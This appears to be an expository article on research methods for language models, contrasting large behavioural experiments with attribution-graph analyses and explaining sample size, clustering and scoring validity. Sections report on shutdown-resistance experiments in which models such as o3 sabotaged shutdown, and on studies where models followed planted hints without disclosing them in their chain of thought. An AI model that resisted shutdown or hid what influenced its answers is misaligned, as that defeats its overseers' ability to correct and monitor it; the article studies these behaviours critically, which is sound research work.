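# Large behavioural experiments and per-prompt internal analyses as evidence about language models

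## What are the two kinds of evidence, and how is each produced?

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers choose the training data and procedure but do not write the rules by which it answers, so nobody can find the reason for an odd answer by reading its code. Researchers look for the reason in two main ways. In a behavioural experiment, they change the prompt, the text that the model receives, and measure the model's outputs without looking inside it. In a per-prompt mechanistic analysis, they study the internal computation that produced the model's output on one particular prompt. The best-known product of such an analysis is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. Researchers draw it from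 an approximate copy of the model.

A small mistake about code can illustrate both kinds of evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weights model from Google, made the mistake when asked to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the fraction is at least 0 and below 1, so the rounded product runs from 0 to 9 and the result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Why did Gemma get the upper limit wrong?

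The parameter names may have caused the mistake, since a "max" is usually the top of a range. The model may also be unable to follow the arithmetic, or the cause may be elsewhere in the script. A behavioural researcher would edit the prompt to test each possible cause in turn and see whether the mistake goes away. An interpretability researcher would start from the point in the answer where the model produced the "9" and trace back which internal features pushed towards it. These features might respond to the word "max" and feed others that represent an upper limit, or they might be part of an arithmetic error.

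### A behavioural experiment, step by step

The behaviour has to be defined precisely enough to count. For each response, Karvonen and colleagues asked a yes/no question to identify the mistake, namely whether the response describes the function's output as having an upper limit at or near `max`. Responses that give the correct upper limit or never state the range score no. The researchers fixed the question's wording before they tried any edits and used the same wording for every batch of answers. A researcher who can reword the question after seeing the answers can usually find a wording that suits the hypothesis. Preregistration extends this precaution to a whole study by having researchers make a dated public commitment to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they have the data.

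The next step is to create a counterfactual prompt, a copy of the original that differs in one feature. Here the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else in the code. Changing only one feature is easy in a short function but harder in a long conversation, where an edit can accidentally alter something else. A judge model screened the study's edits for such unintended changes and rejected about one in ten.

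The software that runs a model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, so one answer to each version would be weak evidence. The researchers drew 30 answers to each prompt at the same settings, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the frozen question about each one. The error appeared in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt (87%) and in 1 of 30 after the renaming (3%). Thirty answers per prompt are ample for detecting a difference that large, but would usually miss a difference of five percentage points. The probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is called its statistical power.

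One edit seldom rules out every rival explanation. In the study's more thorough investigations, an AI agent ran 10 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, including some chosen to refute the obvious alternatives. For `randomNum`, other names that suggest a range (`upper` and `lower`) also brought on the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. This is good evidence that the names cause the error, but weaker evidence that Gemma can do the arithmetic, because an answer that skips the range is also scored as error-free. Someone would have to read the 29 error-free answers to find out how many got the range right. The experiment also doesn't show how the names have their effect inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a behavioural claim that counterfactual experiments can test.

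### An attribution graph, step by step

The natural parts to trace inside a network would be its neurons, but a typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, and a diagram made of such parts is hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by building a replacement model with more readable parts. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The replacement keeps the attention blocks and substitutes for the MLPs a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are the "features" of the graph. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For each layer ℓ, with *x* as the input and *y* as the output of the original MLP, the transcoder computes

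feature activations: *a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU( *W*enc(ℓ) · *x*(ℓ) )

reconstructed output: *ŷ*(ℓ) = sum over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of *W*dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · *a*(ℓ′)

where JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ* and *y* plus a penalty on active features, so that on any given token nearly all of them stay at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The copy remains approximate. With the largest transcoder for a smaller research model, the replacement's top choice of next token agreed with the original's on half of a set of test prompts from which the researchers had removed the easy cases.

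They then run a single prompt. To keep the copy close to the original, they freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model produced and add back, at every point, whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

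Freezing attention also makes the arithmetic of influence simple. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

the activation of the source times the strength of its connection to the target, and the edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. The price is that the graph records what information moved from one word to another and omits why the attention blocks moved it.

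Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute edge weights, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix *A*. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths. The researchers keep the nodes that most influence the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and lose about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

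In 2025, people labelled the remaining features themselves. A researcher reads the passages on which a feature is most active, looks at the tokens it promotes, and decides what it represents. The researcher then puts features that play the same role on the prompt into one group, called a supernode. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they are grouped together because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt. On another prompt, they might belong in separate groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed.

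The labelled graph is still a hypothesis about the copy, so the last step is to test it in the original model by turning features up or down. Haiku's graph for "36+59=" showed one path that computes the last digit and others that compute the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, and its last digit was the one 9 plus 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The test therefore supports the separation of the two paths more strongly than an exact account of the digits. The test is also coarse because the researchers usually altered whole supernodes at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

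For the `randomNum` mistake, the corresponding test would be to suppress whatever features represent "upper limit" and see whether the 9 changes to an 11. Like the renaming, this is an intervention, but it changes the network's activations rather than its input.

### Circuits for a whole task

Attribution graphs, which each describe a model's processing of a single prompt, grew out of circuit discovery, an older line of work that studies how a model performs a task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out the task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes circuit analysis as starting from a completion task, a set of prompts specific to it, and the components that take part. Researchers often find those components by activation patching. They copy an internal activation from a run on one prompt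 into a run on another, measure how far the output shifts, and keep the components whose average effect across the set is large. In early studies, researchers did this by hand. Conmy and colleagues later automated the search, and others used gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without a separate run.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how evidence from a single prompt can differ from an average over many. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien reported how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They used statistics over many such prompts to choose neurons, which suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, whichever year that is. The Goodfire team trained a transcoder on the same model, built a graph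 of its features from the 1711 prompt alone, and then tested those features on about 100 versions with other starting years. The feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" promoted years above 12 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Both features make sense for 1711, but neither represents "greater than" in general. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a prompt that the model handles differently.

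### What an observation costs

A single call to a model takes seconds. Karvonen and colleagues' investigating agent uses Claude Opus 4.6, and at the prices they quote, a call with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs just under two cents. Each complete investigation included 10 to 15 experiments of 30 answers each and cost about $1.90, or roughly half a cent per answer from the target model. That figure covers the Opus calls that found the behaviour, chose the edits and checked the conclusion, but not the cost of running the target models, which the researchers hosted on their own servers.

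An attribution graph requires a transcoder, which is trained once per model and can then be used for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for the version with 9 billion. Reading each prompt's graph was the larger obstacle. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) puts this at "a few hours of human effort" even for prompts of only tens of words, and a 50-line script is much longer than that.

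In May 2025 Anthropic released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can also annotate and share the graphs in a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia, and test hypotheses by changing feature values. Newcomers studying a supported model, such as Gemma-2-2B, are spared the initial setup work, but they still have to interpret the graphs.

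Researchers have begun to use language models to help interpret attribution graphs. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write a set of related prompts, then use fixed rules to group features by how they respond to those prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, also automate the descriptions of the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the simplest method, giving GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asking it to sort the features. They cite an estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. Their method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

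The automatic labels may not be as good as human ones. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, Patel and colleagues tested how well a language model could tell, from a group's description, which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and 81% of automatic groups of similar size. But a coherent group can score well on this test without capturing the computation, and on arithmetic prompts the automatic labels were too coarse to recover structure that earlier work had found. The method also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, which a human reader would use. In a trial on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, a second model picked out ten graphs for human review, and the reviewers found two of them interesting.

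AI agents have also started doing the stage after labelling. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes hypotheses about each component of a circuit and designs experiments to check them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent states what a component computes, on which words, and what it passes on, in a form that a test could refute. So by 2026, the hours Anthropic reported are no longer a fair estimate of the time needed for a first draft of a short graph on a small open model, though they may still be fair for a graph that somebody has checked.

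### Existence claims and prevalence claims

The work each prompt requires limits how many prompts a researcher can examine, and the number needed depends on the claim. One clear case can establish an existence claim, which states that a model uses a given mechanism at least sometimes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with a line ending in "rabbit", and Anthropic's researchers found the concept of a rabbit active before the model began the second line. When they removed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended the line with "green". So the model plans a rhyme ahead at least sometimes. Anthropic's summary, that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", is broader than this one couplet can support.

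A prevalence claim is about how often a model uses a mechanism or shows a behaviour across a defined set of prompts, so it needs a sample from that set. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. Their automatic labels identified features for the middle step (here, Texas) in 97 of the 100 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. The labelling had missed such features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing the features lowered the probability of the right answer. Automatic labelling made it practical to support a prevalence claim with internal evidence, and this claim applies only to questions of this form put to this model.

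A large amount of behavioural evidence does not necessarily show how common an error is. Gemma made 26 errors in 30 answers to one prompt, and 3,000 more answers to that prompt would only give a more precise error rate for it. Measuring how often Gemma misstates the range of a function in the scripts people send it would require a sample of those scripts.

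## How much can an experiment with thousands of prompts establish?

Suppose a researcher does collect a sample of the scripts that people send, and wants to know whether neutral parameter names lower Gemma's error rate across all of them. The number of scripts needed depends mainly on how small a difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of prompts in each condition is

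*n* = (*z*α/2 + *z*β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The square bracket contains the sum of the variances of a yes/no score in the two conditions. Each variance is largest when the rate is 50%. The two *z* values come from the normal curve and depend on how much risk of error the researcher accepts. α is the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, usually 5%. β is the probability of missing a real difference, so the statistical power is 1 − β. At 5% significance and 80% power, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

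A researcher needs 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,400, prompts per condition to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 35%. Distinguishing 30% from 32% takes about 8,400 per condition, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest effect that a planned study can reliably detect. Near a 50% rate, this is about 36 percentage points with 30 answers per condition and a little over 60 with 10, though the approximation is rough for samples this small. If renaming the parameters in Gemma's prompt had moved the error rate from 50% to 60%, a study with 30 answers per version would have found a significant difference only about one time in eight. When it did, the measured difference would have been at least 25 points, because nothing smaller is significant with 30 answers per condition. A small study can therefore miss a modest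 effect or exaggerate its size.

### Matched pairs

The formula above assumes that the two conditions use unrelated prompts. With counterfactual prompts, the researcher can instead compare two versions of each script directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers this case. Miller wrote it for two models that answer the same questions, but it applies equally to one model that answers two versions, A and B, of each prompt:

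*n* = (*z*α/2 + *z*β)² × (ω² + σ²A/*K*A + σ²B/*K*B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, *K* is the number of answers drawn per prompt, and σ² is the average variance among repeated answers to the same prompt. If *x* stands for a prompt's own underlying rate, then

ω² = Var(*x*A) + Var(*x*B) − 2 Cov(*x*A, *x*B)

Pairing helps through the covariance. A script that is hard for the model in one version is often hard in the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. When the rates vary equally in both versions and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves ω². (Miller's worked example puts this saving at a third, but its variances and covariance imply a half.) If the prompts are unrelated and each gets a single yes/no answer, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the one for two rates.

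If the same five-point difference arises because an edit introduces the error in 7.5% of scripts, removes it in 2.5%, and leaves the rest unchanged, the variance of the paired difference is 0.10 − 0.05² = 0.0975. The researcher then needs about 306 pairs, or 612 prompts, compared with about 2,750 prompts for unrelated samples. Pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed if the model erred at random, with the same probability on every script, because there would be no stable differences between scripts to subtract.

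### Answers, wordings and items

A measured rate can vary for three reasons. The model may answer the same prompt differently on another draw, it may respond differently to another wording of the same item, and items differ from one another. If a researcher uses *I* items, writes *W* wordings of each and draws *K* answers to each wording, the variance of the overall rate is

V(items)/*I* + V(wordings)/(*I* × *W*) + V(answers)/(*I* × *W* × *K*)

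Drawing more answers per question shrinks only the last term, the variance between answers to the same question. Miller works with two of the layers, questions and answers, and gives an example in which the rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Drawing two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half, but drawing more can never cut it by more than two-thirds. On the same assumptions, 3,000 calls to a model give a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points with 3,000 questions asked once each, and about 5.8 points with 100 questions asked 30 times each.

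Collecting repeated answers is still useful when questions are scarce. With 198 questions, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired rates, and the other assumptions unchanged, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. Repeated answers are also the right choice when the claim concerns one particular prompt, as it did for the animation script.

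Some researchers remove the variation between answers to the same question by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most probable token. Miller advises against this unless the model at temperature zero is itself the object of study. In a true/false test, the model will always get a question right if it previously answered it correctly 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it previously did so 40% of the time. This replaces variation between answers, which repetition would have averaged out, with variation between questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples. The average score can also change, and in another example it rises from 67% to 75%.

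### When 3,000 prompts are not 3,000 observations

Few researchers write 3,000 prompts one at a time. More often they write perhaps 100 templates and fill each in 30 ways, with different names, numbers or settings. Prompts from one template tend to get similar scores, so the thirtieth adds less information than the first did. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. With *m* prompts per template, the variance of the overall rate exceeds that of an independent sample by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

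design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information. For 100 templates of 30 prompts each, an ICC of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9 and an effective sample size of about 770, while an ICC of 0.5 gives a design effect of 15.5 and an effective sample size of about 190. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 1.8 percentage points with 3,000 independent prompts to about 3.5 points with an ICC of 0.1 and 7 points with an ICC of 0.5.

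Filling in each template more times soon adds little information. As the number of fillings per template, *m*, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of templates divided by the ICC. At an ICC of 0.5, a hundred templates are therefore equivalent to at most 200 independent prompts. Another 3,000 fillings of the same templates would increase the effective sample size by about three, while spreading those 3,000 prompts over a hundred new templates would increase it by about 190.

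In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to a mistake in experiments on language. Experimenters tested many people on a short list of words, then calculated their statistics as if those words were the whole language. Their results might hold for new people but not for new words. An experiment on a single language model has, in effect, one participant, so only its prompts can support a general conclusion.

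Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the similarity within groups from the data. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and adds the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same group. These products cancel out on average if the scores within a group are unrelated, while a group with identical scores counts as one observation. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88. By the design-effect formula, the DROP questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the 2,500 MGSM questions about as much as 700. For RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, the factor was 1.10. The similarity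 within groups evidently varies a great deal between tests, so researchers have to estimate it each time.

In a paired experiment, the relevant ICC is the ICC of the within-pair differences. Grouping prompts by template therefore reduces precision only slightly if the templates respond to an edit in the same way, even when their error rates are very different. If the edit works in some templates and fails in others, the number of templates again limits what the experiment can show.

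### Planted hints and stated reasoning

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor these passages for signs of bad intent, which works only if the passages mention what influences the answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested this behaviourally by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, generally gave some other justification.

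Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and added one of seven kinds of cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the cases in which adding the cue changed the model's answer to the cued one. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning described the cue's effect, and merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. DeepSeek-R1 described the effect in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. The rate depended as much on the kind of cue as on the kind of model. When the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model mentioned that the question had changed its answer.

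The selection step excludes most of the data. The cues changed about 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, so 1,000 questions yield only 100 to 300 cases with an apparent influence to disclose. Some of these are false alarms, because small changes in the prompt and randomness in the software switched 1% to 5% of answers without any cue. When such a switch lands on the cued option, a chain of thought that omits the cue is accurate, but the test still marks it as unfaithful.

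*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 12 open-weights models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. There were several hundred cases per model on average, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 50 points.

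Young also concludes that a model's family and training predict acknowledgement better than its size. The sample for that claim is 12 models, and asking each of them another thousand questions would not enlarge it. Size accounted for 7% of the variation between models, a correlation of about 0.26. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. Testing another thirty models might help distinguish between these possibilities.

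The rates for one model also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 test supplied the six kinds of hint that Young used, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young found a rate of 74.8%, and suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the newer study's judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. All three are differences of design, so larger samples in either study would not have removed the 36-point gap.

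The statistics in this line of work have improved. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weights models with hints about a user's preferences, for instance that the user is politically conservative. The hint appeared in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The experiment used 5,000 prompts, but these were variations on only 100 scenarios, made by combining these conditions with different preferences and sources of the hint. Each prompt was run three times, so each scenario produced 150 transcripts per model, and more for models tested at several levels of reasoning effort.

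Gema and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 100 scenarios at random with replacement, recalculated the result using every transcript from each scenario drawn, and repeated this 2,000 times. The spread of the recalculated results shows how much the finding depends on the particular scenarios. To compare two conditions, they used the same draw of scenarios for both, which kept the results paired by scenario. For the open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B, the paired estimate showed a difference of 5.9 points between the two places where a hint could appear, with an interval from 4.2 to 7.5, even though the separate intervals for the two places overlapped.

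They also reported two rates that earlier tests tend to combine. The first is the share of preference-following answers in which the reasoning includes an explicit decision to tailor the answer. The second is the share of all hinted prompts that passed their filters in which the answer follows the preference without such a disclosure. A model that follows hints 10% of the time and never discloses it has a disclosure rate of zero, but only 10% of its answers are silently tailored. A model that follows hints 80% of the time and discloses it in half of those cases has a disclosure rate of 50%, but 40% of its answers are silently tailored. On all 15 models, silent tailoring was more common when the hint came from a tool, by 3 to 21 points. With the scenarios properly counted, this shared direction across 15 models is better evidence for a general pattern than any one of the rates.

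### Shutdown resistance and the wording of instructions

A dispute in 2025 was about experiments that tested a few prompt wordings many times each. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems.

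Palisade then tried four clearer wordings. The most emphatic added that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Sabotage became more frequent when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers set general rules, and when it warned the model that it would "never run again".

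One reader of the post rewrote the prompt as a scoring rule that gave the model points for the shutdown once it had been announced. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini avoided it once. With a line like Palisade's warning added, each model avoided shutdown in 0 to 2 of 100 runs. The reader had adjusted the wording by trial and error on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the least likely to reflect that tuning.

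Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* was still in preparation when Palisade's post came out. The researchers rebuilt the environment and changed the instructions to test whether a drive for self-preservation was needed to explain the behaviour. They ran 1,000 episodes per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted an episode as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that triggered the shutdown.

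| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

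In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance across 500 episodes. When no failure occurs in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, and for 500 trials it is about 0.6%. Those limits apply only to the exact prompts the team used. For the broader claim that clear instructions stop resistance, each wording counts as one observation, and the two groups tested only about half a dozen wordings between them. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they were less effective than DeepMind's own prompts.

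The step from 84% to 100% also doesn't test precedence alone, because the clarified prompt told the model to keep requesting the next problem as well. The researchers added this instruction because they had noticed that the model sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's 79 in 100, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind also counted cases where the model saved its work or looked at a file first. The two sets of trials establish that wording has a very large effect on behaviour in this environment. They don't establish the motive, since different mechanisms could produce the same rates.

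### Representative prompts and valid scores

Miller's framework treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite population of possible questions. In practice, researchers use an existing exam or write their own scenarios, so the margin of error applies only to further questions of the same kind. Chua and Evans note that their tasks are artificial and may not reflect realistic use. Few people tell a chatbot which answer a Stanford professor favours, so even a very precise estimate of how often models fail to mention that cue is weak evidence of how often they leave out influences on their answers in ordinary conversations.

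How researchers build their prompts can change a result even when the topic stays the same. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and judge models to predict how a language model would answer an altered version of a yes/no question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Explanations improved the predictions overall, but the gain depended on how the question had been altered and on who was predicting. Swapping a key term for a synonym or a broader term produced the largest gains for a weaker judge in four of six settings. For a stronger judge, changing a quantifier such as "all" to "some" produced some of the largest gains. Adding background facts left the stronger judge little to gain, because it already predicted 63% of those answers correctly without an explanation. Researchers who used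 only one kind of alteration would have measured its gain precisely and might have taken it for a general figure.

A score can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the match between a measurement and the concept it is meant to measure. In *Experiments*, lecture slides for a Princeton course, Horta Ribeiro (2026) points out that no statistic can establish it. Researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence, such as agreement with other measures of the same concept.

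Young's test shows how much a result can depend on the scoring method. Two methods scored the same 10,276 cases. In one, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
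|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A phrase search ranks a professor's opinion as the influence that models acknowledge most, while the other scorer ranks it among those they acknowledge least. The phrase search accepts any sentence in which a professor believes something, even if the model then claims to have reached the professor's answer independently. Overall, the two scorers give acknowledgement rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The margin of error on either figure would be under one point if all 10,276 cases were independent, and only about four points if the cases from each of the 498 questions counted as a single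 observation. The 13-point gap comes from different definitions of acknowledging a hint, so more prompts would only measure it more precisely.

Mentioning a hint may also not be a yes/no matter. *Thought Branches* (2025) took chains of thought that had followed a hint without mentioning it and cut them off after each sentence. It then added each partial chain to a prompt without a hint and had the model continue it many times. Across 40 problems, the share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the partial chain grew longer. The hint seems to have biased a series of small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, so a reader often couldn't find a single sentence in which it took effect. The word "Wait", which models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

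Using a second scorer is an easy way to find out which conclusions depend on the definition. Gema and colleagues rescored every transcript with a judge from a different developer. For all 15 models, the new judge found more stated decisions to tailor the answer. Some of the rankings changed, but the direction of the main comparisons did not. Their evidence that models disclose less when a hint arrives through a tool is therefore stronger than their evidence for any particular model's disclosure rate.

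## How much can a few internal analyses establish?

At an hour or two per graph, a researcher who reads attribution graphs by hand may have ten prompts to report where a behavioural experiment has 3,000. Suppose those ten are a random sample from a defined set of prompts, and the same mechanism appears in all of them. If its prevalence in the whole set is *p*, the chance of finding it ten times in ten is *p*¹⁰. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

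*p*¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

Ten out of ten is therefore compatible with a mechanism that is missing from three prompts in ten. If the mechanism appears in none of the ten, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit of about 26%, so the mechanism could still operate on a quarter of the prompts. The same two formulas give the limits for other sample sizes:

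| Prompts analysed | Lower limit if all show the mechanism | Upper limit if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 40% | 53% |
| 10 | 69% | 26% |
| 25 | 86% | 11% |
| 100 | 96% | 3% |

One clear case can establish that a mechanism exists, but it is compatible with almost any prevalence above zero. To claim with the same confidence that the mechanism operates on at least 95% of prompts, a researcher would need to find it in 72 cases in a row. Mixed results give less precise estimates. If the mechanism appears in seven of ten cases, the interval for its prevalence runs from 35% to 93%.

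These limits assume that the analysis detects every mechanism present and reports no false ones. They also assume random sampling, but the best-known published graphs weren't randomly sampled.

### Prompts that yield a readable graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks ranging from mental arithmetic to refusing harmful requests. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that this is hard to quantify. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect.

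Suppose a team tries 40 prompts, gets ten readable graphs and finds the same mechanism in all ten. The prevalence in the sample is

prevalence = (share readable × prevalence among readable) + (share unreadable × prevalence among unreadable)

which here comes to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × *u*. If nothing is known about the other 30 prompts, *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the prevalence among the 40 can be anything from 25% to 100%. The 69% limit would apply only if the unreadable prompts resembled the readable ones. If the 40 are themselves a random sample from a larger set, sampling error lowers the bottom of the range for that set to about 13%. Trying 400 prompts and reading 100 would raise it to about 21%, but the top would stay at 100%.

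How misleading the ten cases are depends on why the other graphs failed. Some fail because of the kind of computation involved. Attribution graphs don't show why attention moves information, which is sometimes the part that matters. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, its graph traces the letter B to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs can also fail on unusual text. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin.

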